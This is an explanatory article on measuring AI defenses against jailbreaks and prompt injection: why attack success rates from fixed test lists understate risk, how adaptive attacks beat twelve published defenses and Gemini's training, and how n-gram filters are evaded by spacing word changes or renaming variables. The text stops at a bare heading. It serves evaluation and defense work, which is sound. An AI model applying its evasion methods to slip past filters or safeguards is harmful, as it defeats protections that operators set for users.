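# Testing AI defenses when the attacker chooses the perturbation

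## What a robustness score measures and how it misleads

Adversarial robustness is an AI system's ability to keep behaving as its operator intends when someone deliberately chooses inputs to make it misbehave. Companies that run chatbots and AI agents add protections against such people, and researchers grade these protections by attacking them. The usual result is the *attack success rate* (ASR), the percentage of test cases in which the attacker reaches the goal despite the protection. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that people routinely use these rates to claim that one system is safer than another or that a protection has helped. Much of the theory behind such tests comes from work on image classifiers, spam filters and malware detectors. It also applies to language models, but testing them is harder because the same request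 can be worded in a great many ways.

### A filter in front of a chatbot

Suppose a company offers a public chatbot and forbids it to help with fraud. A user can still ask for a message impersonating a bank, and the chatbot might write it. The company therefore adds a small program that reads every request and either passes it to the chatbot or returns a refusal.

The chatbot is the *target system*, the model or agent that needs protecting. The program is a *defense*, which is anything a developer adds to an AI system to stop an attacker reaching a goal, such as a filter, a prompt or extra training. The program is also a *check*, because it inspects a text and passes or blocks it. Extra training is a defense but not a check. The fraudulent message is the *attack goal*, which is what the attacker wants the target system to do, however the attacker words it.

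After a refusal, the user can change the request and try again. A *perturbation* is a change to an input meant to alter the defense's response while keeping the attack goal, and a *perturbation family* is a group of perturbations that change the same thing. Deliberate misspelling changes the characters. A *semantic change* expresses the same request differently, through a paraphrase, another register or another language. A *structural change* rearranges the request by splitting it up, spreading it over several turns or placing it inside a document. Any of these may get past the filter because it responds to *surface features*, which are properties of the text such as its vocabulary, rather than to what the text asks for.

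Much of this vocabulary comes from image recognition, where a perturbation is clearly defined. The attacker starts from a given picture and may, for instance, alter no pixel by more than a fixed amount. Text has no equivalent limit. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) sorts attackers by what they are free to submit, from changes to a given example that no human could notice to any input at all. The chatbot user is near the unrestricted end, in a group the paper calls "content-constrained input". This user doesn't have to start from a given text or make the result seem natural; the input only has to carry its payload. A malware author can likewise rewrite a file at will, as long as it still does its damage.

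A *threat model* states what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and what resources the attacker has. For the filter, it might say that the attacker wants the fraudulent message, can type any text over any number of turns, sees whether the chatbot refuses, cannot change the program or the model, and has a free account and one afternoon. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attacks under similar headings. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defense, because without one a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false. The paper also advises developers to assume that the attacker knows how the defense works, a rule cryptographers have followed since the nineteenth century and call Kerckhoffs' principle. A defender may keep a secret, such as an encryption key, if it is easy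 to replace and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. A filter's design does not qualify, because replacing it means building another filter.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

The user in this example is attempting a *jailbreak*, an input with which a user gets a model to do what its developer forbids. In a *prompt injection*, someone other than the user hides instructions in data that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and those instructions divert the model from the user's task.

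*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why the distinction matters for scoring. A refusal is often the right answer to a jailbreak, but if an agent drops everything when it meets an injected instruction, the attacker has still spoiled the user's work. The paper therefore also counts how often the agent finishes the user's task, both under attack and on clean data. Both kinds of defense also interfere with harmless traffic. For a check, this is measured by the *false positive rate*, the share of harmless inputs that it blocks. A filter that refused every request would have an ASR of 0% and a false positive rate of 100%.

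Writers disagree about what counts as prompt injection. Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, complained that a NIST report had misclassified jailbreaking as "direct" prompt injection. Two published scores for "prompt injection" may therefore cover different attacks.

### Tested inputs and allowed inputs

Suppose a tester assembles *n* cases, each with one attack goal. For case *i*, let Sᵢ be every input that the threat model allows and that keeps the goal. This set is normally far too large to write out, so the tester tries only a part of it, Aᵢ. A *judge*, which may be a person, a rule or another model, decides whether each attack succeeded. Write r(x) = 1 if input x gets the attacker to the goal and r(x) = 0 if it does not. A case counts as a success if the best result among its tested inputs is 1, and the score is the mean over cases:

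measured ASR = (1/n) · Σᵢ max { r(x) : x in Aᵢ }

The quantity that the company cares about has the same form with the larger set in it:

ASR over all allowed inputs = (1/n) · Σᵢ max { r(x) : x in Sᵢ }

Every member of Aᵢ is also a member of Sᵢ, so the best result in Aᵢ can never exceed the best result in Sᵢ. That holds for each case and therefore for the mean:

measured ASR ≤ ASR over all allowed inputs

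The two are equal only if, for every case in which some allowed input works, the tester happened to try one that works.

*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) describes the same relation for image classifiers. The true risk is the average loss when every image receives the worst perturbation within the permitted distance. Nobody can compute that exactly, so researchers report the loss caused by one particular attack, a substitute that Uesato and colleagues call "biased downwards". Ordinary test accuracy is unbiased, so it approaches the right value as fresh test images are added. Running a weak attack more times doesn't remove its bias, because the attack keeps missing the same inputs. Uesato and colleagues call the difference between the true risk and the reported risk *obscurity*. The same good score can mean that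 few harmful inputs exist, or that many exist and the attack cannot find them. One detector in their experiments went from flagging 99.7% of attack images to flagging none once the attack took the detector into account.

A failed attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness, since it rules out only one of very many possible inputs. A single successful input within the threat model is enough to refute a claim of complete robustness. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal because the defender has to show that no attack works.

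How far the measured ASR falls short depends on how the tester chooses the attacks in Aᵢ. A *static test set* is a list of attacks fixed before the test and not revised in response to the defense. An *adaptive attack* is designed or optimized against the defense under test. Both yield a lower bound, but an adaptive attacker chooses each new input based on how the defense responded to the last one.

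### Forty wordings

Suppose, as an invented example, that exactly forty wordings would get the fraudulent message out of the unprotected chatbot. A tester tries ten of them, and the filter blocks all ten. The filter would also block twenty of the others, which leaves ten wordings that still work and that the tester never tried.

| | Blocked | Gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Tested wordings | 10 | 0 |
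| Untested wordings | 20 | 10 |

The measured attack success rate (ASR) is 0%, but ten of the forty wordings get through. A wording picked at random therefore succeeds 25% of the time, and an attacker who can search all forty always succeeds. Trying the forty in random order without repeats takes 3.7 attempts on average and 31 at most.

All of these figures are correct, but they apply to different attackers. The 25% applies to someone who makes only one blind attempt, which may be typical of casual misuse. The 100% applies to someone who has an afternoon to keep trying, and it is the value the formula gives for Sᵢ. The 0% would apply only to an attacker limited to the ten wordings on the tester's list, if one exists.

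Bad luck is a poor explanation for the zero. If the tester had drawn ten of the forty wordings at random, the chance that all ten were among the thirty blocked ones would have been about 3.5%. Real testers cannot draw at random, because nobody has the full list. They use published attacks, and the filter's developers worked from the same publications.

Random sampling can miss failures when the inputs that cause them are rare. Carlini and colleagues describe a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, so the tester will almost certainly mistake the system for one that never fails. An attacker with some hint of which direction to search has a better chance of finding a failure.

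It also matters whether the attacker or the defender has to commit first. Gilmer and colleagues observe that an attacker who commits to a method first defines a distribution of inputs, which the defender can sample and train on. If the defender has to commit first, the attacker can build inputs that depend on the finished defense, so there is no fixed distribution to train on. A static test set reproduces the case where the attacker commits first, but a company that installs a filter and leaves it running has committed before the attacker.

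### Valid inputs and a correct judge

The inequality holds only if every tested input belongs to Sᵢ and the judge labels every result correctly. If either condition fails, the measured ASR can be higher or lower than the true ASR.

Some test inputs distort the score because they have no harmful goal to begin with. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts and found that models complied with between 31% and 52% of them unaltered. Some of the prompts, such as a request for tips on using dating apps, asked for nothing that the providers forbid. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two plainly harmless. A model that answers the harmless ones has not failed, yet each answer raises the ASR. Altering a prompt can also remove its harmful goal. If a tester garbles a request until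 nobody could act on it and the filter lets it through, a score that counts passes through the filter will include it as a successful attack, even though it achieved nothing. If the filter blocks the garbled text, Aᵢ gets longer without covering any more of Sᵢ.

The effect of the judge follows from a short formula in the same paper. Let α be the true success rate with one attempt per case, t the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and u the share of failures that it miscounts as successes. Then the expected score is

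expected ASR = t · α + u · (1 − α)

With a perfect judge, t = 1 and u = 0, so the score is α. With a perfect defense, α = 0 and the score is u, so the judge's mistakes alone make some attacks appear to succeed. Chouldechova and colleagues worked through two systems on which exactly half of all attacks succeed, with a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. The expected ASR is 46% for one system and 60% for the other, because the judge makes a different mix of errors on each. It recognizes 76% of successes and miscounts 16% of failures as successes on the first system, compared with 90% and 30% on the second.

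Even when both conditions are met, the inequality applies only to the goals tested, so a filter's score on fraud doesn't measure how well it handles anything else. Chouldechova and colleagues compare an ASR to the survival rate in a clinical trial, which describes the patients in that trial. Applying the rate to other patients requires an argument that the trial resembles the wider population.

### Goodhart's law

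So far, the measured ASR has been too low because the tester's list was short. The problem gets worse when people act on the score. Goodhart's law is commonly worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The British economist Charles Goodhart made the original observation in 1975 about monetary policy, where statistical regularities tended to break down once the authorities used them for control. Gilmer and colleagues consider adversarial robustness an instance of the law.

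*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law. In its basic model, a regulator has a true goal but can observe only a metric, and keeps whatever scores above some threshold. The company is in the same position, because it wants a filter that attackers cannot get around but sees only a test score.

*Regressional* Goodhart is the simplest. If M equals G plus noise, then picking the highest M also selects for high noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone, which correlates imperfectly with skill. The filter's authors face this problem whenever they build several versions and keep the one that tests best. Suppose they build twenty, and each blocks about thirty of the forty wordings, independently of which ten are on the test list. The chance that at least one version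 blocks all ten tested wordings is about 51%. If one does, the authors would publish a score of 0% in good faith, though that version blocks about as many of the forty wordings as the nineteen they discarded.

In *extremal* Goodhart, selection pushes the system outside the range where anyone has observed the link between metric and goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind gauges that read too low in winds stronger than they were built for. A filter learns to separate ordinary requests from known attacks. Text that an attacker has optimized by machine may resemble neither, in which case the filter's classification is unreliable.

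*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone intervenes in a way that changes the metric but not the goal, as when a teacher raises grades without the pupils learning more. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of models trained to please an automatic grader, uses answer length as its illustration. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers run long, but padding an answer does not make it more informative. Similarly, a filter's developer could add the ten tested wordings to its block list. The score would drop to 0%, but the other thirty wordings would get through as often as before. This can happen without any cheating, since training on known attacks is a normal way to build a defense. Carlini and colleagues warn that a defense can overfit to the attack used in its training, and that testing it with the same attack is likely to overestimate its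 robustness.

*Adversarial* Goodhart needs a second agent with goals of its own. In the version that Manheim and Garrabrant associate with Campbell's law, a similar maxim about social statistics, the agent sees the regulator's metric and then acts so that the regulator's selection serves the agent's goals. The chatbot user is in this position, learning from refusals what the filter blocks and submitting something else. Their other version is the cobra effect, named after a (possibly legendary) bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. This version fits the filter's developers if customers or conference reviewers reward a low ASR, because the easiest way to earn the reward is to lower the number.

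The adversarial variant best describes the attacker, and it distorts the score even when the filter's developers have tuned nothing and the tester has been careful. The regressional and causal variants describe the developers, and they would distort the score even without an attacker. Together, the three variants make the score inaccurate because the developers improve the filter on inputs included in the score, while the attacker picks from those left out. The extremal variant matters mostly where attackers use automated search. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left adversarial effects out of its findings on the grounds that the models it studied were too weak to manipulate their grader. That reason does not apply to a public filter, because its adversary is a person.

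Tuning to the score can be useless or harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call these the weak and strong forms of the law and prove that the outcome depends on the discrepancy between measure and goal, with long-tailed discrepancies favoring harm. Extending the filter's block list helps only against the ten wordings. Retraining could be harmful if the new version learned to recognize the ten and in doing so let through others that the old version had stopped.

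### Surface features and the goal

A filter that handles ten wordings of a request can't be relied on to handle the other thirty, because it checks their surface features and not the goal they share. Let φ(x) stand for the surface features that the filter extracts from a text x, and let B be the region of feature values that it blocks. The filter blocks x when φ(x) lies in B, regardless of the attack goal. If the filter is the only protection, case *i* is safe only if φ(x) lies in B for every x in Sᵢ. The attacker only has to find one x in Sᵢ for which φ(x) falls outside B.

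He and colleagues analyzed prompt-injection defenses in similar terms and found that four otherwise very different kinds share a weakness. Each depends on a feature that an attacker could remove while keeping the injected task, for example by rewriting an order as a description. Defenses that mark off outside data in the prompt depend on the model respecting the markers. Classifiers depend on vocabulary or on embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text. Defenses that plant a secret phrase or run a shadow copy of the agent depend on the injection leaving a visible trace. Models trained to ignore injected commands depend on a command resembling those in their training.

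Developers use surface features in filters because they work on ordinary traffic. Most people who want a fraudulent bank message ask for it in obvious words, so those words are good evidence of the goal until a filter gives people a reason to avoid them. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a statistical regularity tends to break down once it is used for control.

Enlarging B would not solve the problem without adding false positives, because requests with the same goal can have different features, and harmless requests can share features with harmful ones. A customer who asks how to recognize a fake message from the bank uses nearly the same vocabulary as the fraudster. A word filter broad enough to catch every wording of the fraudulent request would therefore also turn away people trying to protect themselves.

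A defense can check more directly whether an action serves the user's goal. He and colleagues trained agents to reason, before acting, about whether the next step follows from the user's task, which a prompt injector cannot rewrite. Each of six adaptive attacks had an ASR below 10%. That is good evidence for the approach, though it comes from the defense's own designers and covers only some of the attacks the threat model allows. The method also needs a trusted task to compare against. The filter in front of the chatbot has none, because the attacker states the task and the filter has to infer the goal from the attacker's text.

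## Judging a score from a fixed list of attacks

An attack success rate (ASR) from a fixed list of valid attacks is a lower bound on the rate an attacker could achieve by choosing the attack freely, and only experiments can show how large the gap is. Between January 2025 and June 2026, four groups ran new attacks on models or defenses that had done well against existing attacks. The ASR rose in every study. The smallest average increase was about 12 percentage points, and some individual defenses saw increases of more than 90 points.

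### New attacks on an agent

Three of the groups used AgentDojo, a test environment from ETH Zurich for AI agents, which are models that act through software tools such as an email program. AgentDojo simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. Each test case pairs a *user task*, such as rescheduling a meeting, with an *injection task*, which is what the attacker wants the agent to do instead. The tester puts a prompt injection promoting the injection task in data that the agent will read, and the software checks whether the agent carried out that task. AgentDojo also supplies a static test set of ready-made attacks, which are templates that accept any injection task.

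*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), shows how little testers may learn from such templates. The tested agent ran on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was among the models that best resisted AgentDojo's attacks. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases.

CAISI then brought in testers from the UK AI Security Institute to help design new attacks for this model. The team developed the attacks on a random subset of the office user tasks and measured them on other office tasks that it had set aside. This separation matters because an attack might work only on the tasks used to develop it. The strongest new attack succeeded in 81% of cases. The new attacks also worked in the other three AgentDojo settings, so they did not depend on details of the office tasks.

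The experiment covers one model, and CAISI does not say how many attacks the team tried. Both percentages describe the best attack in their group, so a typical attack of either kind would do worse. CAISI adds that the upgraded model resisted the older attacks much better than its predecessor. It gives no figure for the new attacks on the predecessor, so we can't tell whether the upgrade made the model harder to hijack in general or only with known attacks.

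### Gemini 2.5 and prompts built for Gemini 2.0

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 to ignore instructions hidden in retrieved data. To test this training, the team reused 1,799 prompts with injections that it had optimized against Gemini 2.0. Each injection tried to make the model send out a passport number, a social security number or a password reset token. The attack success rate was 92% on Gemini 2.0 and 18% on Gemini 2.5.

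The team then ran three attack programs directly against Gemini 2.5, trying to steal a passport number through an email tool or a calendar tool. TAP and Actor-Critic write injections in ordinary language, while Beam Search appends random fragments of text. The table gives the ASR of each program's best injection.

| Attack program | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
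|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The 18% is a success rate over a whole collection of prompts, with five tools and three kinds of private data, while the 94.6% is the success rate of the single best injection from one program in one scenario. These differences in scenario and counting method could explain the whole gap on Gemini 2.5 only if they mattered far more on that model than on Gemini 2.0, where the same two kinds of measurement gave 92% and 100%. That is possible to some extent, because differences in difficulty barely show when every score is close to 100%.

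Comparing the two models within a scenario avoids the problem. The ASR fell by about 47 points on average across the six combinations of program and scenario, a real improvement. But an attacker would use whichever program works best, which was TAP in both scenarios. TAP's ASR fell by 46 points in the email scenario but only 5 in the calendar scenario. TAP also needed fewer queries to find its best calendar injection on Gemini 2.5 (2,160) than on Gemini 2.0 (4,320).

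Google trained the model with the email tool but not the calendar tool, which may explain why the email scenario improved more. But the 1,799 reused prompts also involved only tools absent from the training, and their ASR still dropped to 18%. So the training seems to have carried over to new tools when the injections were old, but much less when the injections were also new. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that without the fresh attacks they would have overestimated the model's robustness. They tested the model without the further safeguards in Google's products.

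A fresh attack isn't always stronger than a reused one. The same team put eight defenses around Gemini 2.0 and attacked each with the three programs. In 16 of the 24 combinations, injections optimized against the defended model did at least as well as those optimized against the undefended one. In the other eight, the reused injections did better. The team suspects that some defenses give an attack program poor feedback but remain vulnerable to good injections developed elsewhere. A tester should therefore run both kinds of attack and report the higher ASR.

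One of the eight defenses held up fairly well. It followed the retrieved data with a warning not to reveal private information, and it limited the adaptive version of TAP to a 10.8% success rate in the calendar scenario. The warning could also obstruct users who want the model to share such information with someone they trust.

### Twelve defenses

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025; published at USENIX Security 2026) retested twelve defenses, most of which originally had a reported attack success rate (ASR) near zero. The defenses fall into four types: added prompts, extra training, filters, and secret knowledge (a planted phrase or a shadow run of the agent).

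For each defense, the team chose the adaptive attack it expected to work best. Most were automated, with a language model rewriting an attack in response to feedback. The fixed-attack figures in the table come from the team's own run of one AgentDojo template, except those marked as original. The AgentDojo rows are for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, except for MetaSecAlign, which is itself a specially trained model. Dashes mark defenses the team retested only with adaptive attacks.

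| Type | Defense | Test set | ASR, fixed attacks | ASR, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Undefended model | AgentDojo | 30% | 100% |
| Prompting | Spotlighting | AgentDojo | 28% | 99% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | AgentDojo | 21% | 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | HarmBench | – | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | HarmBench | – | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | Alpaca | – | 100% |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | AgentDojo | 2% (original), 5% | 96% |
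| Filter | Protect AI | AgentDojo | 15% | 90% |
| Filter | PromptGuard | AgentDojo | 26% | 94% |
| Filter | PIGuard | AgentDojo | 0% | 71% |
| Filter | Model Armor | AgentDojo | 28% | 90% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | OpenPromptInject | near 0% (original) | over 80% |
| Secret knowledge | MELON | AgentDojo | 0% | 89% |

Nasr and colleagues warn against using these numbers to compare defenses. HarmBench consists of harmful requests, so its rows concern jailbreaks, while the other test sets concern prompt injection. The attacker's task also varied among the prompt injection tests. An attack on StruQ only had to make the model print a chosen phrase, whereas an attack on AgentDojo had to make an agent take a specific action. The figure for Data Sentinel measures how accurately the hijacked model performed the attacker's task, so it is not strictly an ASR.

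The attackers also had different information about the defenses. Against the filters, the attack program saw the filter's confidence score after each attempt. Against MELON running on the model Llama-3.3-70B, an attacker who knew nothing about the defense reached a 76% success rate, and one who knew its design reached 95%. A lower success rate may therefore reflect a harder task or a less informed attacker.

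The best way to judge what a defense contributes is to compare its score with the undefended row. Spotlighting's 99% is practically the same as the undefended 100%. PIGuard's 71% is a real reduction, but the agent finished only 39% of its user tasks with PIGuard installed, down from 74% without it.

On OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, the fixed template had an ASR of 0% even with no defense installed, so its 0% ASR against every defense tested can't be credited to the defenses. The adaptive search reached 75% on the undefended model and 47% with Spotlighting, so Spotlighting may have helped here, although it was useless on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger search would raise the GPT-5 Mini figures.

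The success rates they report for adaptive attacks are also lower bounds. The team ran a public contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In the 29 scenarios that both the contestants and the automated search attempted, at least one contestant succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

The twelve defenses are not a representative sample. The team left out designs such as CaMeL, in which an agent plans its actions before it reads any outside data. In most of the chosen scenarios, an injection could not have worked against these designs, although they suit fewer tasks. The results are strong evidence against trusting a near-zero score on known attacks, but they don't show that every defense will fail.

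### A smaller rise, measured on different cases

In June 2026, He and colleagues found a smaller increase. They tested seven existing defenses on two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each defense, they took the highest ASR among five fixed attacks and the highest among six adaptive attacks. Averaged over the seven defenses, the highest ASR rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive attacks on Qwen, and from 12.4% to 23.9% on Llama.

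In this comparison, the team ran the fixed attacks on 420 AgentDojo cases but the adaptive attacks on only 40, because adaptive attacks take much more resources to run. For the 40, the team chose cases in which at least one simple fixed attack had already succeeded against the undefended model. This selection can raise the ASR even if the adaptive attacks are no better than the fixed ones. Running the fixed attacks on the same 40 cases would show directly whether it did, but the paper doesn't report that result.

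The undefended models provide an indirect check. They were tested with the same change of cases and attacks but had no defense to get around, so any rise in their ASR must come from the choice of cases or the general strength of the attacks. The table compares this rise with the rise for the seven defenses, using both the highest ASR, on which the published gap is based, and the mean ASR over all attacks of each kind, calculated from the paper's detailed results.

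| Model and measure | No defense | Mean of seven defenses | Extra rise with defenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, highest ASR | 46.2% → 57.5% | 21.7% → 41.8% | 8.8 points |
| Qwen, mean ASR | 33.3% → 32.1% | 12.9% → 23.9% | 12.2 points |
| Llama, highest ASR | 30.5% → 35.0% | 12.4% → 23.9% | 7.0 points |
| Llama, mean ASR | 13.5% → 14.2% | 6.2% → 12.6% | 5.7 points |

On the published measure, the undefended model's attack success rate (ASR) rose by 11.3 points on Qwen, more than half of the 20.1-point gap. On Llama it rose by 4.5 points, about two fifths of the gap. On the mean measure, the undefended ASR barely changed, while the defended ASR roughly doubled. The choice of cases could therefore explain much of the published gap, but probably not all of it. The remaining 6 to 12 points or so appear to come from attacks that get around the defenses.

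This estimate is rough. It assumes that the choice of cases adds the same number of points with and without a defense, although the team picked the cases for their effect on undefended models. With 40 cases, each case is worth 2.5 points, and for a score near 50%, sampling error is about 8 points either way.

The averages also hide large differences between defenses. On Qwen, Prompt Sandwiching's score rose from 25.5% under the fixed attacks to 27.5% under adaptive attack, while PIGuard's rose from 5.7% to 50.0%. The 11-point rise on the undefended model can't easily explain PIGuard's 44-point rise. On Llama, PIGuard had the best fixed-attack score of the seven defenses, at 3.1%, so anyone choosing by that score would have picked it. But it had the worst adaptive score, at 35.0%, the same as with no defense. The fixed list does not always rank defenses wrongly, since MetaSecAlign scored best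 on both measures on Qwen.

The adaptive attacks in this study were also fairly weak. Simple fixed attacks, taken together, had beaten the undefended model in all 40 cases, but the best adaptive attack succeeded in only 57.5% of them on Qwen and 35.0% on Llama. The success rates of all six adaptive attacks on the undefended Llama add up to 85%, so even together they missed at least six cases that the fixed attacks had beaten. The search by Nasr and colleagues, which used up to 800 queries per case, reached 100% on two undefended models. He and colleagues allowed a similar search 200 queries.

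Their models were also less capable. Without an attack, Qwen finished 61.9% of the user tasks and Llama 48.5%. An agent that often fails at the user's task will presumably fail at some of the attacker's too, and Shi and colleagues caution against mistaking such incompetence for security. The smaller rise is therefore weak evidence that fixed lists are more accurate than the other studies suggest.

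### Questions for a published score

A high ASR on a fixed list is informative by itself because the attacks worked. A low one needs more scrutiny, starting with who chose the attacks. A defense's designers have a reason to stop searching for attacks once the ASR looks good, while researchers with a rival defense have a reason to keep going. Neither motive makes a result false. Google, for example, published the 94.6% about its own model. But a low ASR is more convincing when outsiders with time and an incentive to succeed have also tried, as in the contest with cash prizes.

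The timing of the attacks also matters, because a list chosen before a defense existed cannot have been designed to defeat it. A list that was hard for one model may be easy for its successor, as the 1,799 Gemini prompts were. When a paper reports results on a standard benchmark, the attacks were usually chosen before the defense was built.

The developers may have tuned the defense on the same attacks, or on similar ones. Nasr and colleagues note that many defenses use specific attack examples in their design. Releasing whichever version scores best on the list is also a form of tuning. New examples from a familiar template prove little, so it matters whether the test included whole families of attack that were absent from training. In a trial by He and colleagues, training Qwen on additional machine-generated attacks lowered the attack success rate for attacks like those in the training,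 but the rate for one unfamiliar family rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

A defense's score means little without the undefended model's score under the same attacks. The clearest example is GPT-5 Mini, which scored 0% with no defense. If a report compares attacks, the reader should also check that they ran on the same cases.

The percentage may be the average success rate across attacks, the success rate of the best single attack, or the share of cases in which at least one attack worked. Each can be a sensible measure, but switching between them can look like a change in robustness. The percentage also depends on the number of attempts. When CAISI repeated each of five attacks 25 times, the average attack success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

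A fixed list also limits which attacker goals are tested. CAISI found that AgentDojo lacked injection tasks for running malicious programs, stealing data in bulk and sending automated phishing messages. When CAISI added these tasks, it could frequently get the agent to comply. A low ASR for sending an unwanted email would not have revealed that the agent was vulnerable to them.

The report should also give the false positive rate and, for an agent, the share of user tasks it still completes. PIGuard had the lowest adaptive ASR in the table for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but a company might reject it because the agent completed far fewer user tasks with it.

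If the developers ran an adaptive attack and it failed, a reader should judge the attack's strength by checking what the attacker knew about the defense, how many queries it could make, and how often the same attack beat the undefended model. An attack that often fails against an undefended model is a poor test of a defense. Cost is rarely a good reason to skip running an adaptive attack. Shi and colleagues estimated that a highly successful injection against the undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash cost the attacker less than $10.

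## Testing checks that match words or score tokens

Some checks use a calculation so simple that a tester can work out on paper which changes will get past them. Word lists and n-gram filters look for exact matches with stored text. Perplexity filters measure how predictable a text is to a language model. Both types depend on how software splits text into words or fragments, so small changes to the characters can affect their results. The tester can then run experiments to measure how often those changes work on real systems.

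### Counting the changes that defeat an n-gram filter

The simplest check blocks any text that contains a word on a list. Many listed words also occur in harmless requests, so developers often match *n-grams*, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. Some systems use characters instead of words, or *tokens*, the words and word fragments that language models process. An n-gram filter stores the n-grams of texts it should recognize, such as known attacks, and flags any new text that contains one of them.

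A text of L words contains L − n + 1 n-grams, so a 100-word text contains 88 runs of 13 words. Someone who copies a stored text of that length can remove all 88 matches by changing every 13th word, seven words in total.

To see why, suppose an attacker replaces every nth word in a text of L words, which is ⌊L/n⌋ words (L/n rounded down). Any n consecutive positions include a multiple of n, so every n-gram now contains a replaced word. If the replacement words appear nowhere in the stored texts, no n-gram matches. With L = 100 and n = 13, the replaced words are numbers 13, 26, 39, 52, 65, 78 and 91, and the nine words after number 91 are too few to form a 13-gram.

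Removing every n-gram match from a full copy of length L takes at least ⌊L/n⌋ changes, because the copy contains that many non-overlapping n-grams and each needs its own change.

| Length of the n-gram | Changes needed in a 100-word copy |
|---|---|
| 3 words | 33 |
| 5 words | 20 |
| 8 words | 12 |
| 10 words | 10 |
| 13 words | 7 |

The changes only work if they are in the right places. Of the roughly 16 billion ways to choose seven words out of 100, only 120 leave no run of 13 unchanged words, so seven random changes have about one chance in 133 million of defeating the filter. A tester who put random typos in 7% of the words would conclude that the filter is practically unbeatable, even though an attacker who spaced the same number of changes evenly would beat it every time. The attacker doesn't need to know n exactly, because changing every eighth word breaks every run of eight or more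 words.

A smaller n forces the attacker to change more words, but it produces more false positives, because short sequences recur in unrelated texts. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which describes a model for detecting jailbreaks and prompt injections, reports an extreme case. To keep text from their test sets out of the training data, the developers tried a rule that matched runs of four characters. It removed 92–96% of the candidate training examples, so they switched to runs of three words.

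Developers can also require more overlap before the filter flags a text. That reduces false positives but lets the attacker evade the filter with fewer changes. Removing every 3-gram match from a 100-word copy takes 33 changes, but 17 are enough to bring the overlap below half. A word list is the case n = 1, where the attacker only has to replace the listed words, however long the text is.

### Near-copies of training text

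Language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, including private or copyrighted text. A company can try to prevent this with an n-gram filter on the model's output. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues built such a filter and showed that near-copies still get through (*Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, 2022).

As the model writes, their program blocks any token that would complete a stored run of ten tokens, and the model picks another. The team tested this on GPT-Neo, a family of open models, and stored every ten-token run that occurs at least ten times in the models' training data. They gave each model the first 50 tokens of a training passage and compared its next 50 tokens with the true continuation. Their main measure was BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 that reflects how many short word sequences two texts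 share.

The filter reduced copying. Larger models normally copy more, but with the filter the average similarity stayed near 0.6 at every size. Some outputs were still almost identical to the original, sometimes with only one token changed after every ten. Many of these were lists of numbers. The spacing is the same as in the counting argument, although nobody was trying to beat the filter. The model chose another likely token and continued the memorized passage.

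Without the filter, the team found up to twice as many memorized passages when it counted near-copies as well as exact copies. It defined near-copies as outputs with a BLEU score above 0.75. A filter for exact copies would therefore have missed up to half of these passages. The team chose the threshold by inspecting examples, and it warns that a person might not consider every output above it a copy.

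GitHub's programming assistant Copilot had a similar weakness in 2022. An optional filter blocked suggestions that matched public code, apparently by looking for overlaps of about 150 characters. When Ippolito and colleagues prompted Copilot with the opening of a well-known function from the video game Quake, the filter blocked the rest of the function. When they gave the variables French names, Copilot wrote out the whole function with French names.

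Researchers who measure memorization have since developed better ways to count near-copies. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability that a model will produce any text within a small edit distance of the original. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. They could extract 2.57% of Wikipedia passages from the model OLMo 2 32B within that distance, but only 1.42% word for word. An exact-match test would therefore have missed about 45% of the extractable passages.

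There are far too many near-copies for a developer to store as well. Cooper and colleagues calculate that, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has more than a trillion versions that differ from it in at most two tokens. A filter that computes edit distance doesn't need to store them. It would stop the seven-word trick, since seven changes in 100 words is a small distance. It would still pass a full paraphrase, which changes most of the words, and Ippolito and colleagues point out that it can also miss a memorized text rewritten in another style.

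### Rephrased test questions

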